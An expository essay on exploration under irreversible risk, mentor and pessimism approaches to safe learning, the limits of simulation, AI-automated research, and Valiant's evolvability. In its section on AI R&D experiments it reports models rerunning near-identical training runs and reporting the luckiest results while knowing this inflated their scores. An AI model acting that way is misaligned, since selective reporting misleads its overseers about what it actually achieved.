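Here $p$ is the success rate of the worse option and $q$ that of the best. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, $D$ is 0.0204. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so over a million patients the hospital must give the worse treatment to about 680 of them. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states the result for each inferior option separately, so a hospital with several poor treatments needs a separate set of trials for each one.

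$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average trial of the worse option counts against the mistaken idea that it is as good as the best. A recovery on B is 1.2 times as likely if B cures 60 per cent of patients as if it cures 50 per cent ($0.6/0.5$), and a failure is 1.25 times as likely if B cures 50 per cent ($0.5/0.4$). Half of B's patients recover, so a typical pair of results is one recovery and one failure. Together they shift the odds towards the truth by a factor of $1.25/1.2$, or about 4 per cent, which is about 2 per cent per patient. After 680 patients these shifts multiply to odds of about a million to one. The hospital needs odds that long because a mistake would affect a million people, which is why the number of trials depends on $\ln T$.

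The required number of trials varies enormously with how different the options are:

| Success rates | Divergence $D$ | Trials of the worse option in a million rounds | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.0204 | 680 | 68 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.0002 | 69,000 | 690 |

Even in the last row, the loss is small compared with the 510,000 successes that the better option would bring. The loss also grows slowly with the number of patients. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, going from a million patients to a billion would raise the number of trials only from about 680 to about 1,000.

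Lai and Robbins also showed how to achieve this minimum. Their rule gives each option an optimistic estimate, roughly the highest success rate still plausible given its record. The learner tries an option that looks inferior only if this estimate is at least as high as the current leader's average. The confidence required to dismiss an option increases with each round, so the estimate for a neglected option slowly rises until the learner tries it again.

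The figure of 680 is a guide rather than a strict minimum for a million rounds, because the theorem describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, show that some good policies lose far less than the supposed lower bound for as long as anyone could run the experiment. They distinguish three phases. In the first, the learner knows so little that it tries all the options about equally often, and its losses grow in proportion to time. In the second, the differences between the options start to show. The losses grow with the logarithm of time only in the last phase, when the learner is merely confirming what it already believes, and it may never reach that phase if there are many options.

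The number of trials needed also depends on what the learner already knows. If the learner can rule out an option in advance, as a bridge engineer can by calculation, the theorem requires no trials of it. Knowing how good the best option is also helps, even if the learner doesn't know which option it is. A hospital that knew for certain that the better treatment cures 60 per cent of patients could stop trying the alternative once one treatment's cure rate had settled at that level. Garivier and colleagues cite proofs that, with this knowledge, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the trials continue.

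Information gained without using a trial has a similar effect. A gambler, for example, may be able to watch other people play neighbouring machines. *Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) proves that if such observations keep arriving at a steady rate, however low, the total loss also stays below a fixed limit. If they arrive in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, the limit grows only as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. An artificial mind could get such information by watching its neighbours or, where simulation is accurate and takes little compute, by simulating the options it is not using.

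### Trials that cannot be undone

In the hospital example, each mistaken trial results in 0.1 fewer cures on average. The calculation changes if one trial can ruin everything that follows. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two possible worlds. In the first, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 every time, but taking action $b$ even once leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to start with one action or the other, and either choice permanently reduces its reward to 0 in one of the worlds. Greater intelligence does not help, because the agent gets no evidence about which world it is in until it acts, and by then it cannot undo a wrong choice.

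Kosoy calls the fatal state a trap. Many learning methods with performance guarantees assume there are no traps, or judge the learner as if it started afresh after each attempt. Kosoy points out that some of them would eventually enter every trap they came across, because they include a phase of random exploration. Entering traps is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery or spacecraft control.

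In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a more general result about agents whose choices are guaranteed to eventually become as good as the best still available to them, in any environment that a computer program could describe. Such agents exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one called Inq, which is more inclined to explore the more it expects to learn.

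The main step in the proof shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it has tried one a hundred times with poor results and decides never to try it again. Another possible environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but the hundred-and-first attempt there would bring the greatest possible reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent cannot give up on a course of action, however many times it has failed.

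Suppose that a course of action carries at least a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the agent each time, and that opportunities to take it keep recurring. The agent will take it again and again. After 10,000 attempts its chance of survival is at most $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and with unlimited attempts the chance falls to zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, which is why the title includes "killed or incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues think an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost most of its ordinary powers, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whom the staff do not trust with a pen. The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. But all the agents known to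 have the guarantee would be destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

An agent that walks into a trap can still count as eventually optimal, because eventual optimality only requires its choices to become as good as the best ones still open to it, and in a trap all choices are equally bad. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than its name suggests, and an agent has to take risks that could be fatal to get it.

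### Three ways to avoid traps

The easiest solution is to give up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, will stop exploring when the likely benefit no longer outweighs the likely loss. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will never come and a 25 per cent chance that it has already come. It also values each round's reward 10 per cent less than the previous round's.

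Trying the second option once at the start, and giving up if it fails, is worth 0.5875 on average to this agent, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the second option yields nothing on round 100, the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that it will never yield anything. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up.

The drawback is that the agent may give up too soon and never find out that it did. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Most people would say he was right not to try, and nearly all sensible exploration requires such decisions. But these decisions rely on a prior, and an agent whose prior is wrong about which experiments are fatal may miss a great improvement or walk into a trap.

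A learner can also get help from someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and more than three exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7 per cent of its moves.

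This is a small test, and the proof does not show that Mentee is safe overall. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but when it acts on its own judgement it can still conclude that something dangerous is harmless.

Kosoy proved a limit on how often such an agent has to ask its advisor for help. The agent takes an action by itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have taken that action. If the agent plans sixteen times further ahead, the limit only doubles. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action, and that the number of situations and hypotheses is finite.

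*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that may face infinitely many situations. The agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it has already seen, and otherwise relies on its experience of similar ones. Its average loss compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend towards zero. But learning is much slower when situations take more numbers to describe. Halving the limit on the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds if one number describes each situation, and about four million times as many if it takes ten.

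The most advanced mind in existence may have nobody to ask about a step that no one has taken. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to that of parents, who try to let a child explore at the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck. A mentor does not have to be cleverer than its pupil, so human beings or an earlier version of the mind might serve. But a mentor can demonstrate something new only by taking the risk that the pupil was trying to avoid. Giving the mentor a veto is not enough either, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a mentor who would never happen to carry out some complicated and dangerous plan may still fail to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it.

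The remaining approach is pessimism, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) develop in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent lists the most probable theories of its world until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent. It judges each plan by the listed theory under which that plan does worst, then chooses the plan with the best worst case. They prove that, for a suitable set of theories and a high enough degree of pessimism, the agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless one has happened before, so its designers do not have to know in advance which disasters to forbid.

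The theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the first instance of some catastrophe might also avoid the first instance of a cure. Pessimism discourages exploration so strongly that Cohen and Hutter give this agent a mentor too, and they guarantee only that it will eventually do as well as the mentor. The ideal form of the calculation is also far too large for any real computer. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment in which an extreme version of pessimism did more harm than good.

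Results that rely on neither a mentor nor pessimism usually assume that the agent knows a good deal at the outset. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes earlier results in which the agent gets no outside help. They assume that it already knows one completely safe way to behave, periodically returns to its starting point, and can see how dangerous its actions have been. These assumptions roughly fit an aircraft designer with a reliable existing model and a wind tunnel, but not a civilization about to alter all of its minds at once.

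Such a civilization could reduce the danger by not altering all its copies at once. Cohen and colleagues mention an agent that arranges to run a copy of itself on another machine, and they accept that losing the original might then not count as the agent's destruction. Similarly, a civilization that tried a risky change on one copy could survive a failure and learn from it, as long as the damage stayed contained and the other copies found out what had happened. The change could still be fatal to that copy, but only dangers that could reach every copy would still be traps for the civilization as a whole.

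## Where simulation replaces experiment and where it does not

A civilization could try a risky change in a simulation instead of on a spare copy, so that a failure would waste only computing time. This works only if the simulation produces the same result as the real world would. People who write about superintelligence disagree about how often it would. Some expect a fast enough mind to need very little data, while others expect it to spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

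### The dispute over "thinkism"

Yudkowsky made the case for the fast mind in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, and the 4,194,304 bits form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have most of a theory of the five-dimensional world in the pictures, and the fifth picture hardly surprises them.

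The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders, slow-witted aliens, stand for its makers. The aliens think they are sending a few frames of video, but the people have a decade to study each frame. The people eventually trick the aliens into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into molecular machines. All this takes three days in the aliens' time.

Yudkowsky concludes from a story about physicists that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks even the physicists in his story come nowhere near that limit.

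Yudkowsky decided how simple the alien physics would be, so the story is not evidence of what a real mind could deduce. He is right about the limit, though, and he adds an important qualification, that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits contains only about 52 bits, and a photograph contains millions, but no number of photographs of the Moon will reveal the password. The apple is also a slightly odd example, because an AI that can read the internet can look up general relativity, though not the consequences of known laws that nobody has yet calculated or observed.

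The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain enough data. Likewise, he argues, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He adds that experiments on living things take time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly expects people to simulate cells at high speed one day, but he says they will still have to test the simulations against real cells, which live at their usual pace. He repeats the argument in *The Thinkism Fallacy* and adds that persistence and imagination often achieve more in science than a high IQ.

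Kelly ridicules a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves the protein folding problem in a few hours and has working nanotechnology within days, but the protein folding part now looks less far-fetched. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold made a great many later experiments unnecessary, but it could do so because it had learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over about half a century.

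Kelly and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different quantities. Suppose a project needs $n$ rounds of experiment, each of which depends on the one before. Its total length is

$$T = n\,(t_{\text{thought}} + t_{\text{world}}),$$

where the two times are how long the researchers think in each round and how long they then wait for a result. With ten rounds, six months of thought and six months of waiting, the project takes ten years. An infinitely fast thinker would finish in five, and Kelly is right that extra speed could not reduce this any further. But a better thinker might also need fewer rounds, because it would choose its experiments more carefully and learn more from each. If it needed only three, it would finish in eighteen months. Yudkowsky's story is mainly about reducing $n$.

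### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubts both that it would transform the world in days and that a shortage of data would make it nearly useless. Borrowing from economics, he argues that the value of extra intelligence depends on whether something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

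Amodei names five things that could limit what AI can achieve. Cells, animals and machinery work at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and customs rule out some experiments and delay others. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

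He expects all of these obstacles except the laws of physics to weaken over time, because intelligence can be used to reduce them. It might lead to a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or to build the larger accelerator sooner. In the formula, this would reduce the waiting time as well as the number of rounds.

Amodei, a former biologist, uses biology as his main example. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks enough talented researchers could make ten times as many. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system called CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit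 genes.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. People who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories as well as better ideas, and the use of CRISPR looks obvious partly because we know it worked. Nobody has counted the equally promising ideas that researchers pursued for years without success. Amodei calls his estimates guesses. He uses the same definition of powerful AI in his later essay on its risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

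### Mathematics and proof checkers

Checking a result in mathematics requires no physical experiment. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 times 97 is 8,051, although finding those two factors takes longer. Proofs are also quicker to check than to find. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the stated rules. A mathematician with a checker can try any number of bad ideas, since the checker will quickly reject them.

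In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A single agent would need about a century of continuous work to match those hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so it is unclear how much of the method the agents found themselves.

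This would be trial and error on a very large scale, without physical experiments. But any proof the agents found would be about the equations rather than about water. Real fluids consist of molecules, which never reach infinite speeds, so the equations stop describing a real fluid wherever they predict infinite speeds. Someone would need a finer model or an experiment to find out what a fluid would do there.

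Even when every rule is known, thinking may require trying things out. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on questions that a superintelligence could not answer, gives chess as an example. DeepMind trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network chooses moves without searching through possible continuations. It plays fast games at grandmaster level but is weaker than Stockfish, which does search. Nobody has proved that a network of practical size could not catch up, but so far the best players get part of their strength from trying moves in a simulation. In chess, that simulation is perfect because the rules define the game completely.

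### Why simulations of matter go wrong

Chemists and materials scientists also know the relevant laws, but they can't calculate with them exactly. An example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The Schrödinger equation fixes the band gap in principle, but each electron repels all the others, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of their positions. On a grid with ten points in each direction, describing $N$ electrons takes $10^{3N}$ numbers. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, would take $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

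Researchers therefore solve easier equations. The most popular method, density functional theory, tracks only the density of electrons at each point and has to approximate their effects on one another. The simplest version often gives a band gap less than half the true size. A more careful method, GW, is much more accurate. Van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev (2006) compared its results with measurements in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, and even their fullest version was off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

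Accuracy is expensive. The running time of the simple method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and that of GW as the fourth power. Suppose the simple method needs one minute on a supercomputer for 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in how their costs grow:

| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
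| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A superintelligence might find a better approximation, or build a quantum computer large enough for the calculation. There is probably a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can get in a given time, and some critics of the fast-mind view reply that there must be one. But nobody has shown where it lies for any particular material, and it could be far beyond what present methods achieve.

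An inaccurate simulation can save a great deal of laboratory work. Suppose 1,000 possible materials vary in quality along a bell curve, and the simulation's errors are spread as widely as the real differences. The material with the highest predicted score will be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. Without the simulation, a laboratory would have to make and measure about 55 randomly chosen materials to find one as good. But the simulation will have predicted about 4.6 standard deviations, twice the material's real advantage, because a high score comes partly from real quality and partly from error in the material's favor. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how large the errors usually are, which they learn by comparing earlier predictions with measurements.

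A calculation for pure silicon does not give the exact properties of a real block of silicon, which contains impurities that someone would first have to identify.

### Drugs and automated laboratories

The human body is much harder to simulate than a crystal. *The Structure of Opacity* points out that a drug's effect is the long-run behaviour of a whole body with many feedbacks, so even someone who knew every molecular rule would usually have to observe the effect. The essay predicts that nobody will ever simulate a body atom by atom. This prediction is unproven, but no such simulation is in sight. A rougher simulation would have to correctly model the feedbacks that matter in the disease being studied.

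Clinical trials give some idea of how far prediction helps. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the drugs discovered with AI that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, which tests whether the drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. This pattern would be expected if AI were good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but no better than other methods at identifying which biological process to interfere with. But with only ten drugs in Phase II, the true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

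Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced of these drugs in development. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target protein and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These two groups had fewer than 20 people each, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. A faster computer could not have shortened the 12 weeks, and it will not shorten the years needed to find out whether patients on the drug live longer.

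Amodei answers that AI should run experiments as well as analyse data, by directing people or laboratory robots. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, was an early test of this idea. Its robots mixed and heated powders, software identified the products from X-ray measurements, and the system then chose what to try next. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that in about two-thirds of the reported successes, the product was probably a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.

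The robots worked quickly, but the software that judged the results was unreliable. Some fields have cheaper and more reliable tests. In directed evolution, for example, chemists make many random variants of an enzyme and measure directly how well each one works, so they can improve the enzyme without being able to predict which change will help.

### Experiments in AI research

Experiments in AI research are training runs, and as with rule 30, nobody knows a general way to get the result with less computation than running the process. This makes AI research harder to speed up than mathematics, even though it all happens inside computers.

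In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested how well AI models can do such research unaided. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on a GPU, the type of chip used for training. This computing time cost thousands of dollars. Each model had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

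Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 per cent without the correction for its technique slowing down training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. If repeated runs of the same technique typically differ from their average by a point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points better than that average by chance alone. The records show that both models knew this would inflate their scores.

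Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

The study tested particular models on one task with one budget, so it does not establish a limit in principle. People invented the technique, so an intelligent researcher can find it. Owen and Bye add that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

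*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses. AI agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. Among other faults, the agents were bad at abandoning dead ends and managing resources. These are failures at trial and error itself, because it requires judgement about when to stop.

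Models do much better when a quick and reliable score is available. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, provided that the answers can be checked. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports on people who had eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of an AI model. Those who used Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. A program's running time is easy to measure, and so is training speed, which Prime Intellect measured in a contest for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The contest involved 153 unaided attempts by 18 models, and some attempts lasted eight days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI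 research* warns that success on tasks like these is weak evidence about the rest of AI research, where it is often unclear what would count as an answer.

The need for training runs helps explain why computing power matters so much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, but he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments.

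AI researchers save computing power by experimenting on small models first, which is a kind of simulation. Sometimes this works well. Kaplan notes that researchers can use a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to forecast how capable it will be after the first stage of training. But some algorithms help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. A researcher who tested it only on the small run might dismiss the 10 per cent gain as noise, and the larger run uses 100,000 times as many operations.

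Davidson agrees that this would slow down AI systems trying to improve themselves, but he thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to full scale. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill, researchers at Epoch AI, consider the larger question of how much a million AI researchers, each better than the best human, would speed up progress. They think existing estimates rest on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

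### What decides the case

Four questions account for most of the differences between these fields.

| Problem | Does anyone know the laws? | Is simulation cheaper than the real thing? | What checks the answer? | How long does the check take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | There is no real thing to test | A proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Band gap of a crystal | Yes | Yes, if errors of several per cent are acceptable | Measuring a sample | Days or weeks |
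| Effect of a drug | In part | No adequate simulation exists | A controlled trial | Months or years |
| New way of training an AI | Yes | Only on smaller models | Repeated test scores | Hours to months |

Knowing the physical laws is not enough to predict a result without an experiment, as the example of table salt shows, and it is not always necessary. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from patterns in earlier measurements, without following the physics of folding.

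The quality of the check matters more. With a perfect checker, a variant that passes is a real success, even if it took 10,000 attempts to find. An unreliable checker gives bad variants a chance to pass by luck on every attempt, so a longer search can produce more false successes as well as more true ones. The A-Lab ran into this problem by accident, and Fable 5 did so knowingly.

*The Structure of Opacity* adds that people often cannot tell in advance whether a problem has a shortcut. They conclude that it has none after looking for one and failing, but one may still exist. The same would apply to a superintelligence, although it would presumably search faster and miss fewer shortcuts.

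A mind that wanted to improve itself would know its own code, and it could test many changes as quickly as researchers now test a training program. To get faster at proving theorems, for example, it could give each variant the same thousand problems and have a proof checker mark the answers. Testing whether a variant would stay honest for a century would be much harder. A variant that ran 100 times faster than a person could live through a century of its own time in a year, but the real people and institutions it dealt with would still react at their usual speed. Simulated ones could react fast enough, but somebody would first have to show, without the help of a proof checker, that they behave like the real ones.

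## Selection and reasoning compared on the same tests

However a mind obtains its test results, it can use them for selection, by keeping the variants with the best scores and making altered copies of those. Or it can use them for design, by studying them to work out what to build next. If selection made better use of the same results, a mind that relied on design would fall behind one that let its variants evolve, even if both ran the same number of tests.

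### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, proposed a model in which this comparison has a precise answer. An organism is a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer in every situation, such as whether a cell should make a certain protein. A list of $n$ yes-or-no facts describes the situation, for instance which other proteins are present. Some ideal rule $f$ always gives the best answer. The organism gains a point whenever its own rule $r$ agrees with $f$ and loses one whenever it doesn't. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, its fitness is

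$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that is right half the time scores 0.

Each generation, selection tests a limited number of mutants on a sample of situations. If any mutants beat the current rule by a clear margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that scores about the same may replace it. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point, and if the population, number of generations and sample size grow only as some power of $n$ rather than exponentially.

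Suppose the ideal answer is "yes" only when facts 1, 2 and 3 all hold, and all combinations of facts are equally common. An organism that always answers "yes" is right in one situation out of eight, so its fitness is −0.75. A mutant that answers "yes" only when fact 1 holds is right in five out of eight and scores 0.25. A mutant that answers "yes" only when fact 4 holds also improves, to 0, even though fact 4 is irrelevant, because it answers "no" more often and "no" is usually right. Once the organism has all three correct requirements, dropping fact 4 raises its fitness from 0.875 to 1. Some small change always brings a measurable improvement, and Valiant proves that such rules are evolvable when all situations are equally common.

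Selection in this model uses only each variant's total score, not which situations the variant got wrong or what those situations had in common. Valiant's reason for this restriction is that the relationship between genes and behaviour may be extremely complicated, and nothing in evolution understands it.

A learner with a record of the individual situations and their right answers can calculate any variant's total score. It can therefore imitate selection exactly by listing the mutants, counting how often each one agrees with the record, and adopting a better one. So in this model, a learner with such a record can learn whatever selection can learn.

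Vitaly Feldman identified exactly how much selection can learn. A statistical query is a request for an average over all situations, such as how often the right answer is yes when facts 1 and 2 both hold. A correlational query is a request only for how well a proposed rule agrees with the right answers. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) recounts his earlier proof that the evolvable classes in Valiant's original model are the same as those learnable from correlational queries. If variants can give graded answers, and fitness depends on the square of each error, selection can learn everything that is learnable from statistical queries of any kind.

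The equivalence also means that a reasoner that receives only total scores has no exponential advantage over selection with well-chosen mutations, though smaller differences can still matter. For rules with 50 facts and a fitness of at least 0.9, Valiant's proof uses samples of roughly $(50/0.1)^6$ situations, or about $10^{16}$. By a standard bound, a learner that sees individual examples needs fewer than 1,000 to be 90 per cent sure of the same accuracy. It starts by requiring all 50 facts, then drops any fact that is missing from an example where the right answer is yes. Both figures are guarantees, and selection may need far fewer situations in practice.

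### A problem that gives selection nothing to follow

On some problems the difference between selection and reasoning is exponential. Suppose there are 50 bits, and the right answer is yes if an odd number of the bits in an unknown subset are 1, a rule called a parity. Each variant is a guess at the subset, so there are $2^{50}$ possible variants, or about $10^{15}$.

If the right subset is bits 1 and 3, a variant that uses bits 1 and 2 gives the right answer whenever bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is exactly half the time. Every other wrong variant is also right exactly half the time. It gives the wrong answer when the bits that are in either its subset or the right one, but not both, have an odd sum. Flipping any one of those bits switches the sum between odd and even, so odd and even sums are equally common. Every wrong variant therefore has a fitness of exactly zero, whether it is wrong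 about one bit or all 50.

Selection would not favor one wrong variant over another, so it would have to try about half the variants on average. At a million a second, this would take 18 years, and each additional bit would double the time.

Variants of a different kind would not solve the problem. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that learning parities takes exponentially many statistical queries, whatever rules the learner proposes. This is because the squares of a rule's correlations with the $10^{15}$ parities add up to 1, so a rule can have a correlation of 0.01, which means being right 50.5 per cent of the time, with at most 10,000 of them. Selection would have to try more than 100 billion variants to be sure of including one that did even this well.

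A reasoner can treat each example as an equation. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. An input $x$ with answer $y$ (1 for odd, 0 for even) then gives

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{50}x_{50} = y,$$

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Take a case with three bits. If the input 110 gives odd, then $s_1+s_2=1$. If 111 gives even, then $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$, so $s_3$ must be 1. If 011 gives odd, then $s_2+s_3=1$, so $s_2$ is 0 and $s_1$ is 1. The subset is bits 1 and 3.

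With 50 bits, the learner needs 50 equations, none of which can be derived from the others. It gets them from about 52 random examples on average, and 60 are enough in all but one case in 1,000. A computer can then solve the equations in a fraction of a second. A learner that could choose its own inputs would need exactly 50 examples, because it could switch on one bit at a time and see whether the answer was odd.

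The reasoner had to know that the target was a parity. Otherwise it could have inferred nothing about the other inputs from 60 examples, for the same reason that all search methods perform equally on average over all functions. But in the first version of the problem, every variant under selection was also a parity, and selection could not exploit this. The reasoner can also check its assumption, because if the answers were random, the chance that even one parity would fit 80 examples is about one in a billion.

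The method does need accurate answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, a batch of 50 equations will be error-free only about once in 200 attempts. The learner could keep solving new batches until it found a subset that agreed with about 90 per cent of further examples. But with 500 bits, a batch would be error-free only about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Any method that relies on statistical queries can be made to tolerate random errors, and Feldman notes that nearly all the noise-tolerant methods known in 2010 came from such queries. Relying on averages therefore helps when the records contain errors, but it doesn't make parity learnable.

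In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's model for up to 500 generations per run. Selection could find parities of five bits, where there are only 32 possible subsets, but fitness stayed flat with ten or more bits.

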